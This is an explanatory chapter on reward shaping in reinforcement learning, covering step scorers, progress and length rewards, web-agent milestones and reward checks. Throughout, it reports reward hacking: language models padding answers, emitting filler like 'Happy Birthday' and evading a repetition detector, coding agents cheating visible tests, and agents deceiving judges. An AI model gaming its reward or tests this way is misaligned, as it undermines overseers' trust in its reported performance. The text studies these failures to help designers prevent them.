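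Unlike the untrained courier, a language model has already learned from text, so it can often reach the goal before reinforcement learning begins. Training commonly generates several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. A model that solves a problem 40 per cent of the time will fail all of eight attempts only about 1.7 per cent of the time, but one that solves it 1 per cent of the time will fail them all 92 per cent of the time. When every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Progress rewards therefore matter most for hard problems and long tasks.

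### Scoring the steps of an answer

A game can record exactly when an agent passes a checkpoint, but no such record exists for a good step of reasoning, so developers train a second network, called a process reward model, to score each step of a solution. Some train it on human judgements. Others train it on how often a language model reaches the right answer when it completes the solution many times from each point.

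Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a scorer of this kind from a 7-billion-parameter model and a dataset in which people had marked individual steps as right or wrong. On a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, it scored 57.5 out of 100, slightly above the previous best of 56.5, but it still made many errors.

Such a scorer can help choose among finished answers. Cheng and colleagues applied theirs to another model's answers on a mathematics test. That model solved 42.4 per cent of the problems with a single attempt. When it generated 1,024 answers per problem, choosing the most common one raised this to 57.4 per cent, and choosing the one with the best step scores raised it to 62.6 per cent. Training is a harder test of the scorer, because the model keeps changing its answers in whatever way raises the score.

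### Paying for a change in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose scoring a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. They estimate that chance with another model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from where it stands:

step reward = prover's chance of success after the step − its chance before the step.

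If the prover succeeds 50 per cent of the time before a step and 70 per cent of the time after it, the step earns a reward of 0.2. A step that only restates the question earns about 0, because the problem is as hard as before.

A simpler design would reward the chance itself, and the restatement would earn 0.5. When Setlur and colleagues tried this, the model learned to begin every answer with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In one example, it then calculated the number of ways to choose a committee of 4 from 25 people as 104,005 instead of 12,650. Correct solutions would have earned more, but training did not lead the model to them. The researchers saw similar results in several runs.

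The proposal resembles potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. The final chance is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so with exact estimates the step rewards add up to a second completion reward minus a constant. In practice, a network estimates the changes in the chance of success and can be wrong. The training method also credits each step only with its own change, not later ones, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not strictly apply.

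The model in training isn't useful as its own prover, because standard training methods already compare each step with the model's average result from the same point. A very strong prover isn't useful either, because it can solve the problem whatever the step contains.

One way to get a suitable prover is to give the model K attempts and count a success if any is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table shows the reward for a step that raises q from 10 to 20 per cent.

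| Attempts, K | Prover's chance before | Prover's chance after | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 0.25 |
| 32 | 96.6% | 99.9% | 0.03 |

When Setlur and colleagues used step scores to search for solutions with a small model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. The best number depends on the problem. If a step raises q from 80 to 90 per cent, it barely improves the chances of a prover with four attempts, which was already almost certain to succeed.

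They also trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on a combination of step rewards and a reward for the final answer. Both became more than 7 per cent more accurate than the same models trained on final answers alone, and matched those models' accuracy with about a fifth or a sixth of the training. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, although the models in training soon surpassed it at solving the problems. A prover therefore doesn't have to be an expert, as long as its chances of success differ between good and bad steps.

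### What happens when step scores add up

Cheng and colleagues' scorer rates each step on whether it is correct, not on how much it changes the chance of success. Standard reinforcement learning would train the model to maximise the sum of these scores. They illustrate the effect with a wrong answer in which the model spends three steps thinking about the problem and six trying to solve it.

| Step | Part of the answer | Score | Sum of this and all later scores |
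|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 |

If we ignore comparisons with other answers, training makes a step more likely when the sum in the last column is positive and less likely when it is negative. The three thinking steps therefore become more likely. Step 4 becomes less likely despite its high score, because the mistakes that follow it make its sum negative. The model would have earned more by stopping after the thinking steps, which total 2.71, than it did by attempting a solution. Similarly, the courier that parks at square 9 keeps its checkpoint rewards without delivering anything.

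In the experiments, models trained on summed scores learned to think about problems without solving them. Cheng and colleagues used about 8,000 mathematics problems and generated eight answers to each problem in a batch. Performance collapsed at training step 25. The model's average across five mathematics tests fell from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent by step 80. Adding a reward of 1 for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

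Their remedy is to judge an answer by its worst step. In the example, the whole answer then scores −0.70. The steps up to and including the worst one share the blame, and those after it get 0. To fit this into existing training programs, the researchers multiply each score r by the weight

exp(−r/T) / (sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps),

and then add up the weighted scores as usual. The lower T is, the more the worst step dominates. They set T to 0.1, which gives step 7 about 82 per cent of the weight here.

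| Reward for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model | Average across five tests |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Summed step scores, at training step 80 | about 30% |
| Correct final answers | 48.3% |
| Worst step score | 48.3% |
| Worst step score, plus correct final answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Cheng and colleagues give the average for the worst-step rule alone as 49.3 per cent, but the five results they list for it average 48.3, the same as for rewarding correct final answers. The step scores did speed up training, which reached a given accuracy on one of the tests in about 30 per cent as many training steps. Almost all of the gain from combining the two rewards came from one test, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent. But on two other models, the combination also scored 2 to 4 points higher than either reward alone.

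These results come from the best saved version of each model, which makes the worst-step rule look more stable than it was. When the researchers used that rule alone, the model started to exploit the scorer at around training step 270. It gave replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or no reply at all. The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave high scores to harmless remarks that should have been followed by an answer.

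The worst-step rule removes the reward for adding more steps, but it does not reward finishing. In the example, the model's worst score would have been 0.75 whether it stopped after its three thinking steps or went on to write six perfect solution steps. The model needs a completion reward to encourage it to finish, and training remained stable with checks on only a tenth of the problems.

### Wrong steps that lead to right answers

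Not all researchers agree that a wrong step should lower the reward. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues against scoring steps by their immediate prospects. Suppose a model can either take a step that leads directly to the answer or make a mistake, notice it and recover. A perfect judge would rate the mistake lower, and training would discourage it. But a model that never makes mistakes in training gets no practice in correcting them, which it will need to do on harder problems. The team therefore rewards only the final result, so that a successful recovery gets the same reward as a flawless solution.

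The worst-step rule has the opposite effect, giving an answer that corrects a serious error the same low step score as one that never recovers. Under Setlur and colleagues' proposal, the model loses some reward for the error but regains it by correcting it. This seems the better compromise when the scorer can detect a recovery. However, the three groups used different models and problems, and none compared all three approaches.

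### Milestones for agents that use websites

An agent carrying out a task on a website has clearer milestones than one solving an equation. To copy a software project, for instance, it must find the project's page, click the copy button and choose an option. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found that 42 to 49 per cent of failures in the agents they analysed came from getting stuck partway, often by repeating the same actions.

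The researchers had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, list milestones for each task and check which ones the agent had reached. They then trained a network to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1, using training examples in which they had filled in the values between milestones. If an agent reaches the first of three milestones at step 2 and the second at step 4, its progress is 0.33 at step 2, 0.5 at step 3 and 0.67 at step 4. In a successful run, progress then rises steadily to 1 at the last step, even if the agent reaches the last milestone earlier, so that the final steps also earn a reward.

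At each step, the agent receives

task reward + α × (progress after the step − progress before it),

where α sets the size of the progress reward. The formula leaves out γ and does not return the potential to zero at the end, so an agent that fails keeps its progress reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not meet the strict conditions for potential-based shaping.

This matters if an agent can reach the goal without all the milestones, which was common. Only 60 per cent of successful runs reached every milestone, and 21 per cent of the runs that reached every milestone still failed. Suppose α is 0.5 and success is worth 1. If the progress score simply counts milestones, an agent that reaches all three and then fails earns 0.5. A shortcut that passes one milestone and succeeds a fifth of the time earns 0.2 + 0.17 = 0.37 on average, so the agent earns more by reaching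 every milestone and failing. The researchers try to reduce this risk by deriving the progress reward only from successful runs. A smaller α would also help. At 0.2, the shortcut earns 0.27 on average and the failed run earns 0.2.

They tested their agents on 165 tasks on copies of real types of website, such as a shop and a discussion forum.

| Training of the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 | Tasks completed |
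|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitation of example runs | 30.9% |
| DigiRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method | 33.3% |
| WebRL, another earlier method | 35.1% |
| Milestone rewards | 43.0% |

The method completed 13 more tasks than WebRL. The gap was largest on the site for managing software projects and on the shop's administration pages, where the agent often has to follow a fixed sequence of steps. The two methods did equally well on the map site. The milestones were therefore useful as guidance, even though they defined success imperfectly.

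A designer without a larger model to write the milestones can look for them in the agent's own runs. *MileGPO* (2026) treats situations that recur in successful runs as candidate milestones and those that recur in failed runs as candidate traps. Its tests cover household tasks described in text and a simulated online shop. Rewarding everything that successful runs have in common would not work, because the agent opens the shop's search page in every run, including those where it buys the wrong item. *MileGPO* attributes its gains to checking how much credit each candidate deserves, rather than to spreading rewards freely along successful runs.

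### A reward for shorter answers

Kimi Team and colleagues noticed that their model's answers became much longer during reinforcement learning. The longer answers were more accurate, but they were also expensive to generate, and people often dislike needlessly long reasoning. The researchers therefore added a reward for brevity, which compares several answers to the same problem. For each answer they calculate

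b = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length).

The length reward is b if the answer is correct and the smaller of b and 0 if it is wrong. If all the answers have the same length, the length reward is 0. The researchers multiply the length reward by a weight, w, and add the result to the reward for a correct answer. The table gives the length reward, before weighting, for a group of four answers.

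| Length in tokens | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The bonus is a gated leftover reward, since the model can't earn it with a wrong answer. Kimi Team and colleagues do not give a reason for the gate, but without it the model could earn the full bonus on any problem by guessing immediately.

The penalty for long answers, however, has no gate, so a model loses reward for a long failed attempt but not for a short one. This matters most on hard problems, where even a long attempt will probably fail. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, and the model can choose between the shortest and longest answers in the group. The next table shows how large w has to be before the short answer earns more on average.

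| Chance of being right, short answer | Chance of being right, long answer | No gate | Kimi k1.5's rule | Bonus and penalty both gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.64 |

In the second row, thinking for longer makes the model ten times as likely to be right, but under Kimi k1.5's rule a weight of 0.18 is enough to favour giving up early. Gating the penalty as well would raise that threshold to 1.64, but the reward would then no longer discourage length in hopeless attempts, which may be the longest and use the most compute.

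The rule also makes the reward for each token saved depend on the range of lengths in the group. If the answers range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, saving 100 tokens adds 0.025w to the reward. If they range from 1,000 to 1,100, it adds w. Small differences therefore matter more as the model's answers become more alike in length, and the pressure to shorten them persists. But the comparison adjusts to the problem. If a proof can't be done in fewer than 8,000 tokens, an answer of that length can still earn the full bonus.

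### Why the penalty comes late

In early experiments, the Kimi Team found that the length penalty could slow training at the start. They therefore trained the model without it at first, then applied it at a constant weight for the rest of training.

The formula suggests why the order matters. At the start, the model fails more often, and in some groups every answer is wrong. All the answers in such a group get the same reward for correctness, so their rewards differ only by length, and training pushes the model towards shorter answers. The Mountain Car agent has the same difficulty when it is penalised for using fuel before it has found the flag. A model that already solves many problems gets some long answers right, and the reward for those can offset the penalty.

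The versions of Kimi k1.5 trained to give short answers were still less accurate than the main model. The main model scored 77.5 per cent on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and 96.2 per cent on MATH-500, an easier test. The best results for the short-answer versions were 60.8 and 94.6 per cent. The drop was about 17 points on the hard test and less than 2 on the easy one, as one would expect if hard problems need more reasoning. The length reward is not solely responsible for the drop, because the researchers combined several methods of shortening answers.

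### Token budgets and tool calls

One of those methods was to reduce the maximum answer length, or token budget, in a separate stage of training. Unlike the length reward, which also shortens answers to easy problems, a budget gives the model no reason to use fewer tokens than the limit, so a model with a budget of 4,000 tokens can use all of them on a simple sum. An answer that exceeds the limit earns nothing, even if it was about to succeed. Neither method teaches the model which problems need more thought, unless the reward for a correct answer is large enough to outweigh the benefit of a shorter one.

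Tool calls raise the same question in larger units. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, and a model that answers correctly also receives 0.05 for each unused call out of five. By the condition for spending under a gated reward, a search is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than

0.05q / (1 + 4 × 0.05),

where q is the chance of being right without it. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time should search for any gain above 1.25 percentage points. One that is right 90 per cent of the time should search only for a gain above 3.75 points. It would skip a search that reduced its errors from 10 per cent to 7, even if the user would gladly have paid for it.

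The danger grows if the questions change after training. A model that could answer most of its training questions from memory has learned to search rarely, because searching seldom increased its reward. If users then ask about recent events, this habit will produce wrong answers, even though the reward was reasonable for the training questions.

Penalizing the use of one resource can also lead the model to use more of another. If each tool call reduces the reward by 0.05 and tokens carry no penalty, the penalty encourages the model to do long calculations in writing when a calculator would be quicker and more reliable. If the penalty depends on the number of calls but not their size, the model can pack several searches into one call.

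Cheng and colleagues observed a shift of this kind in one version of their training method, where the calculation used to compare answers penalised those with more steps. The model learned to write its whole answer as a single step with an excessive number of tokens. This defeated the purpose of scoring the steps and did not make the answers shorter. In a game, the environment usually defines what counts as a move, but a language model can often determine where one step ends and the next begins. Any reward or penalty for each step therefore gives it an incentive to change those boundaries.

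### How far a correct answer can be trusted

A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, which makes the completion reward much harder to exploit than a step score. But the program checks only the answer, which a model can get right by guessing or by faulty reasoning. The Kimi Team therefore left out multiple-choice and true-or-false questions because they are easy to guess. They also had a model guess the answers to the remaining problems without any reasoning, and removed any problem it got right within a few guesses.

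A model can also be rewarded for long, repetitive text when its final answer is correct. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the training reward combined step scores, at twice their usual size, with checks of the final answer. Long, repetitive answers were nearly always wrong for the first 360 training steps, but from step 361 some were right and earned a reward. Performance collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried treating highly repetitive answers as wrong, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

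Many tasks have no known solution to compare with. Wang and colleagues used a trained model during reinforcement learning to judge whether a web agent had finished, so their completion reward was itself an estimate. They could check some milestones more reliably than others, since it is easier to tell whether an agent has opened the right page than whether it has correctly answered a question about that page. On tasks without a known solution, the completion reward can have the same weakness as a step score, and making it larger also increases the reward for deceiving the judge.

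## Finding distorted behaviour and changing the reward

When a web agent learns to deceive the model that judges it, its training reward rises just as it would if the agent were completing more tasks. To tell the two apart, a designer needs a measure of the true objective that is not used in training, such as a count of deliveries.

Logging each reward separately shows how much it contributes to the return. The table gives this breakdown for the courier that delivered in half its episodes at λ = 2 and for the motionless one that later replaced it.

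| Courier | Return | From checkpoints | From completion | From fuel | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 16 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 50% |
| Later | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0% |

The fuel column shows that the later courier's higher return comes entirely from keeping its tank full.

Logs don't show how the agent earns a reward, so the designer also has to watch episodes. If an agent uses an exploit in one episode out of 50, a random sample of 20 episodes will miss it about two times in three. The most useful episodes to watch are those in which the agent got a high return but failed the true objective.

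To find out which reward term causes a behaviour, the designer can remove one term at a time and train again, as Pleines and colleagues did in Pokémon Red. This takes many training runs. A reward with four terms needs five versions, the full reward and one without each term, so five runs per version makes 25 runs. The results can also mislead if two terms encourage the same behaviour, because removing either one alone may change nothing.

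### Comparing returns before training

A designer can find many faults without training an agent, by writing down a few good and bad episodes and calculating the return of each. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both returns for nine reward functions, and seven of these gave the higher return to the car that crashes.

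A designer can easily write a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each kilometre of a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 points for a collision. Crashing halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked scores 0.

Even a reward that ranks these two episodes correctly may encourage too much risk. If the collision penalty is 105, crashing halfway scores −100, and ten completed trips make up for one crash. A car that crashes once every 105 kilometres therefore scores as well as one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the nine published rewards. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still score as well as a parked car. One of the nine was for a racing game, to which real-world standards don't apply.

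The same test works for progress rewards. Suppose an agent is certain to finish a level for a reward of C, but could first collect an item worth b, which it keeps even if it then runs out of time. If its chance of still finishing is p, the detour is worth b + pC. This is more than C whenever the risk of failure, 1 − p, is below b/C, so the agent does better by taking the detour. With b = 2 and C = 10, it will accept up to a 20% risk of not finishing the level.

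Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, which they regard as part of the training method rather than the task. But a designer predicting what training will favour has to include it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that the reward function and the discount factor together determine how episodes rank. In Mountain Car, for example, discounting can make standing still rank above a slow climb to the flag.

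The comparison is also useful after training. Knox and colleagues suggest calculating the return of an episode that contains the unwanted behaviour, then recalculating it with only that behaviour removed. If the unwanted version scores higher, the reward is probably at fault. If it scores lower, as with the courier stuck at square 9 in the base case, training has failed to find the better policy. Among the papers they examined closely, eight had rewards that clearly included shaping, and only three of those reported returns. Readers of the other five can't easily tell whether unwanted behaviour comes from the reward or from training.

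These methods catch only shortcuts that someone has thought of or seen. Knox and colleagues suspect that many designers tune a reward by trial and error on short training runs, then train the final agent for longer. The StarCraft agents that began farming shields after learning to win would have passed a short trial, so the designer has to keep measuring the true objective until the final run ends.

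### Exploration rewards and the way agents play

An added reward can change how an agent plays even when the agent still does well on the true objective. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences on five MiniGrid maps. The agent gets the task reward only when it reaches the goal, and gets more for taking fewer steps. The task reward therefore works like a completion reward with a gated leftover reward for time.

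The researchers trained PPO agents with the task reward alone and with three exploration bonuses. The count bonus adds 1/√N for a state the agent has seen N times. The entropy bonus rewards the agent for choosing its actions less predictably, and the curiosity bonus rewards it for reaching situations that a separate network predicts badly. The researchers also tested each bonus with generalised reward matching, a correction meant to leave the best policies unchanged. They did ten training runs for each combination of map and reward, and tuned the size of the bonus for each map and method.

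To compare behaviour, they ran the trained agents for 5,000 steps on each of ten versions of a map and counted the visits to every square. The divergence from the agent trained without a bonus is

(1/5,000) × the sum, over all squares, of |visits − baseline visits|.

The divergence is 0 if the two agents divide their time among the squares identically and 2 if they never use the same squares. Half the divergence is the share of its time that one agent would have to spend in different squares to match the other.

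| Added reward | DoorKey-8x8 | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Count, corrected | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Entropy, corrected | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Curiosity, corrected | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The bonuses affected whether agents learned the task. In DoorKey-8x8, where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, two of the ten runs without a bonus failed. The average final reward was 0.78 without a bonus and about 0.95 with the count bonus. On a larger version of that map, agents learned only with the count bonus, in four of ten runs without the correction and six of ten with it. In FourRooms, where the goal and the starting position change from episode to episode, five of the six bonus schemes lowered the average task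 reward. Agents there spent time exploring rooms instead of heading for the goal.

The divergence figures are harder to interpret. The correction is supposed to protect the original policy, but it increased the divergence in seven of the twelve comparisons. In theory, however, the correction protects the best policy, which the baseline agents had not always found. In RedBlueDoors they failed in two runs out of ten and never settled on an efficient route. The table also lacks a figure for how much two baseline agents would differ from each other.

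That figure matters because the largest divergence, 0.99, comes from an entropy bonus with a weight of one millionth. With six actions, this bonus adds at most about 0.0002 over a hundred steps, which can hardly change which policy scores best. The bonus may have influenced learning before the agent found the goal, or the difference may be due to chance. Training was also short. The paper's settings work out to about 2 million frames per run, although the paper mentions 10 and 20 million elsewhere. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues judged several of the altered routes to be better than the baseline's, so a high divergence is a reason to watch the agent but is not yet evidence of reward hacking.

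### More capable agents and the same flawed reward

A reward that works with a weak agent may fail with a stronger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing and for the Atari game Riverraid, and varied the size of the agent's neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned less true reward. For four of these five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

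One of the traffic rewards was for average speed, although the aim was short journeys. Agents with small networks merged the car they controlled onto a motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then moved faster, which raised the average speed, but the average journey took longer because the stopped car never finished its journey.

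One of the Riverraid rewards resembles a leftover reward for ammunition. It rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, while the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks shot less, but this didn't lower their overall score because they also flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could stay alive without firing. Another Riverraid reward penalised jerky movement too lightly. Using larger networks didn't lower the true reward in that case. With longer training, the training reward and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward fell.

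In most of these tests the flawed reward had a strong positive correlation with the true one, so a high correlation is weak evidence that a reward is sound. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They tested three detectors on five tasks and measured how often each rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

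Later tests with language models gave mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that cheating appeared only above a certain model size, much as in the traffic simulation. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one.

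The results may differ because honest work earns full reward in one setting but not in the other. A correct program passes all the visible tests, so a model that can write one gains nothing by cheating. In the traffic simulation, a car that merges properly always earns less than one that blocks the slip road, so greater ability only helps the agent discover that blocking earns more. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes language models that cheated, solved problems legitimately for a time, then returned to cheating. On easier problems, one model stayed honest while another, which found fewer correct solutions, relapsed. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, both models relapsed sooner.

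### Letting a helper agent learn from the added rewards

Once a designer knows which reward causes the trouble, the easiest fix is often to give it only once, turn it into a potential-based reward, or give it only when a certain condition is met. Some methods instead keep the added rewards to help the agent learn but prevent them from affecting the final agent's goal.

In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) train two agents together in μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game. A helper learns from the shaped reward, while the main agent learns only from the sparse one. The helper chooses 95 per cent of the actions at first. After a set period, its share falls steadily, usually to zero, as the main agent takes over.

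The main agent has to learn from actions that the helper chose. The method therefore weights each update by the main agent's probability of taking the action divided by the helper's probability of taking it. If the helper had a 50 per cent chance of attacking and the main agent had a 10 per cent chance, the weight is 0.2. These weights can make learning unstable, so the program limits their influence.

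The experiments used three tasks. The hardest was to beat an opponent that acts largely at random. Its sparse reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its shaped reward gave 5 for a win but 7 for each combat unit built, with further rewards for gathering resources and attacking. The table gives the average sparse reward over ten training runs. In the short handover, the helper's share began to fall after 0.8 million steps and took another million to reach zero. In the long handover, it began to fall after 2 million steps and took another 7 million. Some versions also skipped every update in which the agent had received no reward.

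| Training | Attack the enemy | Build combat units | Beat the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Helper, short handover | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Helper, short handover, skipping | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Helper, long handover | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Helper, long handover, skipping | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

On the hardest task, agents with the shaped reward built up armies and economies without hurrying to win. One had not won after 6,000 units of game time, while an agent trained with a helper was about to win after 440. Even the best result, 0.52, varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.35).

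The main difficulty is choosing the schedule. The short handover failed on the hardest task, probably because the main agent lost the helper's guidance before it could win by itself. With the long handover, the main agent picked up the helper's habits. When the task was to build combat units, agents trained this way gathered all the resources first, just as agents with the shaped reward did. Agents trained using a short handover with skipping built units while they gathered. The method also depends on a helper that sometimes reaches the goal. A helper trained on the courier's reward at λ = 2 would learn to stay parked, and the main agent would have no deliveries to learn from.

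### The task first, the secondary terms later

A helper is useful when the sparse reward is too hard to find. If the agent could learn the task but penalties for energy or rough movement get in the way, the designer can leave those terms out at first. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, divide the reward into a base part, which covers the task, and an auxiliary part:

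reward = base + w × auxiliary.

Training starts with the base reward alone. When the critic's ratings of the agent's actions have stayed above a threshold for long enough, the program switches to the full reward. It stores both rewards for every step, so the agent can reuse its earlier experience after the switch.

The researchers tested this on 15 simulated control tasks with an added penalty for large actions. The reward for each task is at most 1 per step. At w = 1, an agent that runs six motors at full force would lose 6 per step, so staying still can easily look better than learning to run. Agents trained on the full reward from the start sometimes never learned the task and earned most of their return by avoiding the penalty. The curriculum did as well or better on nearly every task. It made little difference where small movements already suited the task, as in balancing a pole, and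 none where the agent couldn't learn even the base reward.

In a second experiment, a mobile robot received a reward of 100 for reaching a goal, a reward for progress along its route, and auxiliary rewards for speed, smoothness and staying on the planned path. The robot reached the goal more often with the curriculum than without it, especially at high values of w. The best version kept a high success rate at every value of w the researchers tried, although each result comes from only four training runs.

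Freitag and colleagues let the auxiliary terms range from −1 to 1 so that the robot would not crash early to escape penalties. That choice creates a risk that the robot will delay arriving to collect more reward. At w = 1, the three terms can add up to 3 per step, so 34 steps of perfect driving give more reward than arriving does.

The curriculum does not remove such a flaw, because the agent finishes its training on the full reward. If the courier first learned to deliver and the designer then set λ to 2, parking at the start would become the best policy. The courier might keep delivering for a while, since stopping one square short of the exit lowers its return by 8, but a few random early stops would lead it to the higher return. The method therefore suits rewards under which the right policy earns the highest return but is hard to learn, as with the fuel penalty in Mountain Car. The designer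 must also set the threshold for the switch, and the researchers used different values for different tasks. They cite an earlier three-stage curriculum for self-driving lorries that was largely ineffective.

### A limit in place of a price

A leftover reward puts a price on every unit of a resource. Constrained training sets a limit instead, for instance that the courier may use at most 15 units of fuel per episode on average. A common way to enforce the limit is to charge the agent μ for each unit and adjust μ during training:

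new μ = the larger of 0 and μ + η × (average use − limit),

where η sets the speed of the adjustment. While the courier uses too much fuel, the charge rises. If it stays below the limit, the charge falls to zero and the courier has no reason to save more, so it doesn't hoard.

The designer no longer has to choose λ, but has to know what limit is reasonable. Each delivery uses 12 units, so with an average limit of 10 units per episode, the courier could deliver in at most five episodes out of six, parking at once in the sixth to meet the limit. The agent may exceed the limit during training, before λ has settled.

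*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) applies the idea to cheating instead of fuel. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid has to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, one at a time. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug earns as much as picking it up. An agent trained on this reward covered two pieces and delivered none.

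Osei then defined a cost of 1 each time the agent covers dirt, and 1 if it still holds dirt when the episode ends. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or left in the robot's grip, so

sensor gain = deliveries + cost.

If a program stopped the agent from ever exceeding a cost of K, deliveries could not fall more than K below the sensor gain. Osei derived this guarantee but did not test the hard limit. The experiment instead used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost, which is an ordinary weighted term in the reward. The final agent covered nothing and delivered two of four pieces.

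Other changes probably contributed alongside the penalty. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the agent drifted back towards delivering nothing. The results come from a single layout. Osei reports that the equation held exactly for both agents, but the listed gains of 2 and 3 cannot both produce the reported final score of 23 from the same starting layout.

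The equation also shows that the designer knew enough to write the true objective. Deliveries equal the sensor gain minus the cost, so a penalty of 1 per unit of cost would have trained the agent on deliveries directly. A designer who can detect every way of cheating can usually write a correct reward. Limits are more useful for resources such as fuel, where the designer can measure use exactly but finds it hard to choose the right penalty.

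### Reward functions written by language models

Choosing and testing these terms is slow, but language models can do part of the work. The Reward Design Agent by Lee and colleagues writes code that calculates the reward from positions, speeds and contacts in a simulator. The code adds up one weighted term for each step of the task, so most of the terms are progress rewards.

In each of five rounds, the system writes four or eight candidate rewards, trains a policy on each and has a model score videos of the results step by step. It keeps the best candidate and revises it, so a single task can take 20 or 40 training runs.

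On 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, policies trained on these rewards succeeded 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for Eureka and 74 per cent for rewards written by people. On four harder humanoid tasks, the new system succeeded 42 per cent of the time, slightly less often than Eureka, and the human rewards 8 per cent. The human rewards came with the benchmarks and nobody revised them over five rounds, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a person could do with the same budget.

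The generated rewards repeat familiar errors. When the humanoid had to push a package with both hands, an early version of the reward led it to lean its upper body against the package. It always got the package to the target, but scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction, because the reward term for moving the package forward outweighed the term for touching it. The system detected this from the videos and multiplied the forward term by a measure of contact with both hands, which is a form of gating. By the fourth round, the score had risen to 0.68.

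Lee and colleagues' system did not solve a basketball task in which the humanoid has to catch the ball and then throw it. The reward for catching discouraged the agent from trying to throw, much as checkpoint rewards can keep a courier at square 9. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the system struggles when the rewards for early steps conflict with those for later ones.

Checking candidate rewards before training would save many runs. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) proposes using stored episodes to test how often a candidate reward scores successes above failures. It compares the average reward per step to allow for differences in episode length, but this can approve a bad reward. In the earlier example of an agent that earns 0.1 for every step it survives and 5 for finishing, an agent that finishes at step 100 averages 0.15 per step,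 and one that survives to step 1,000 averages 0.1. The test would pass this reward, although surviving has the higher total return. Comparing total returns, discounted as in training, avoids the problem.

### Training without added rewards

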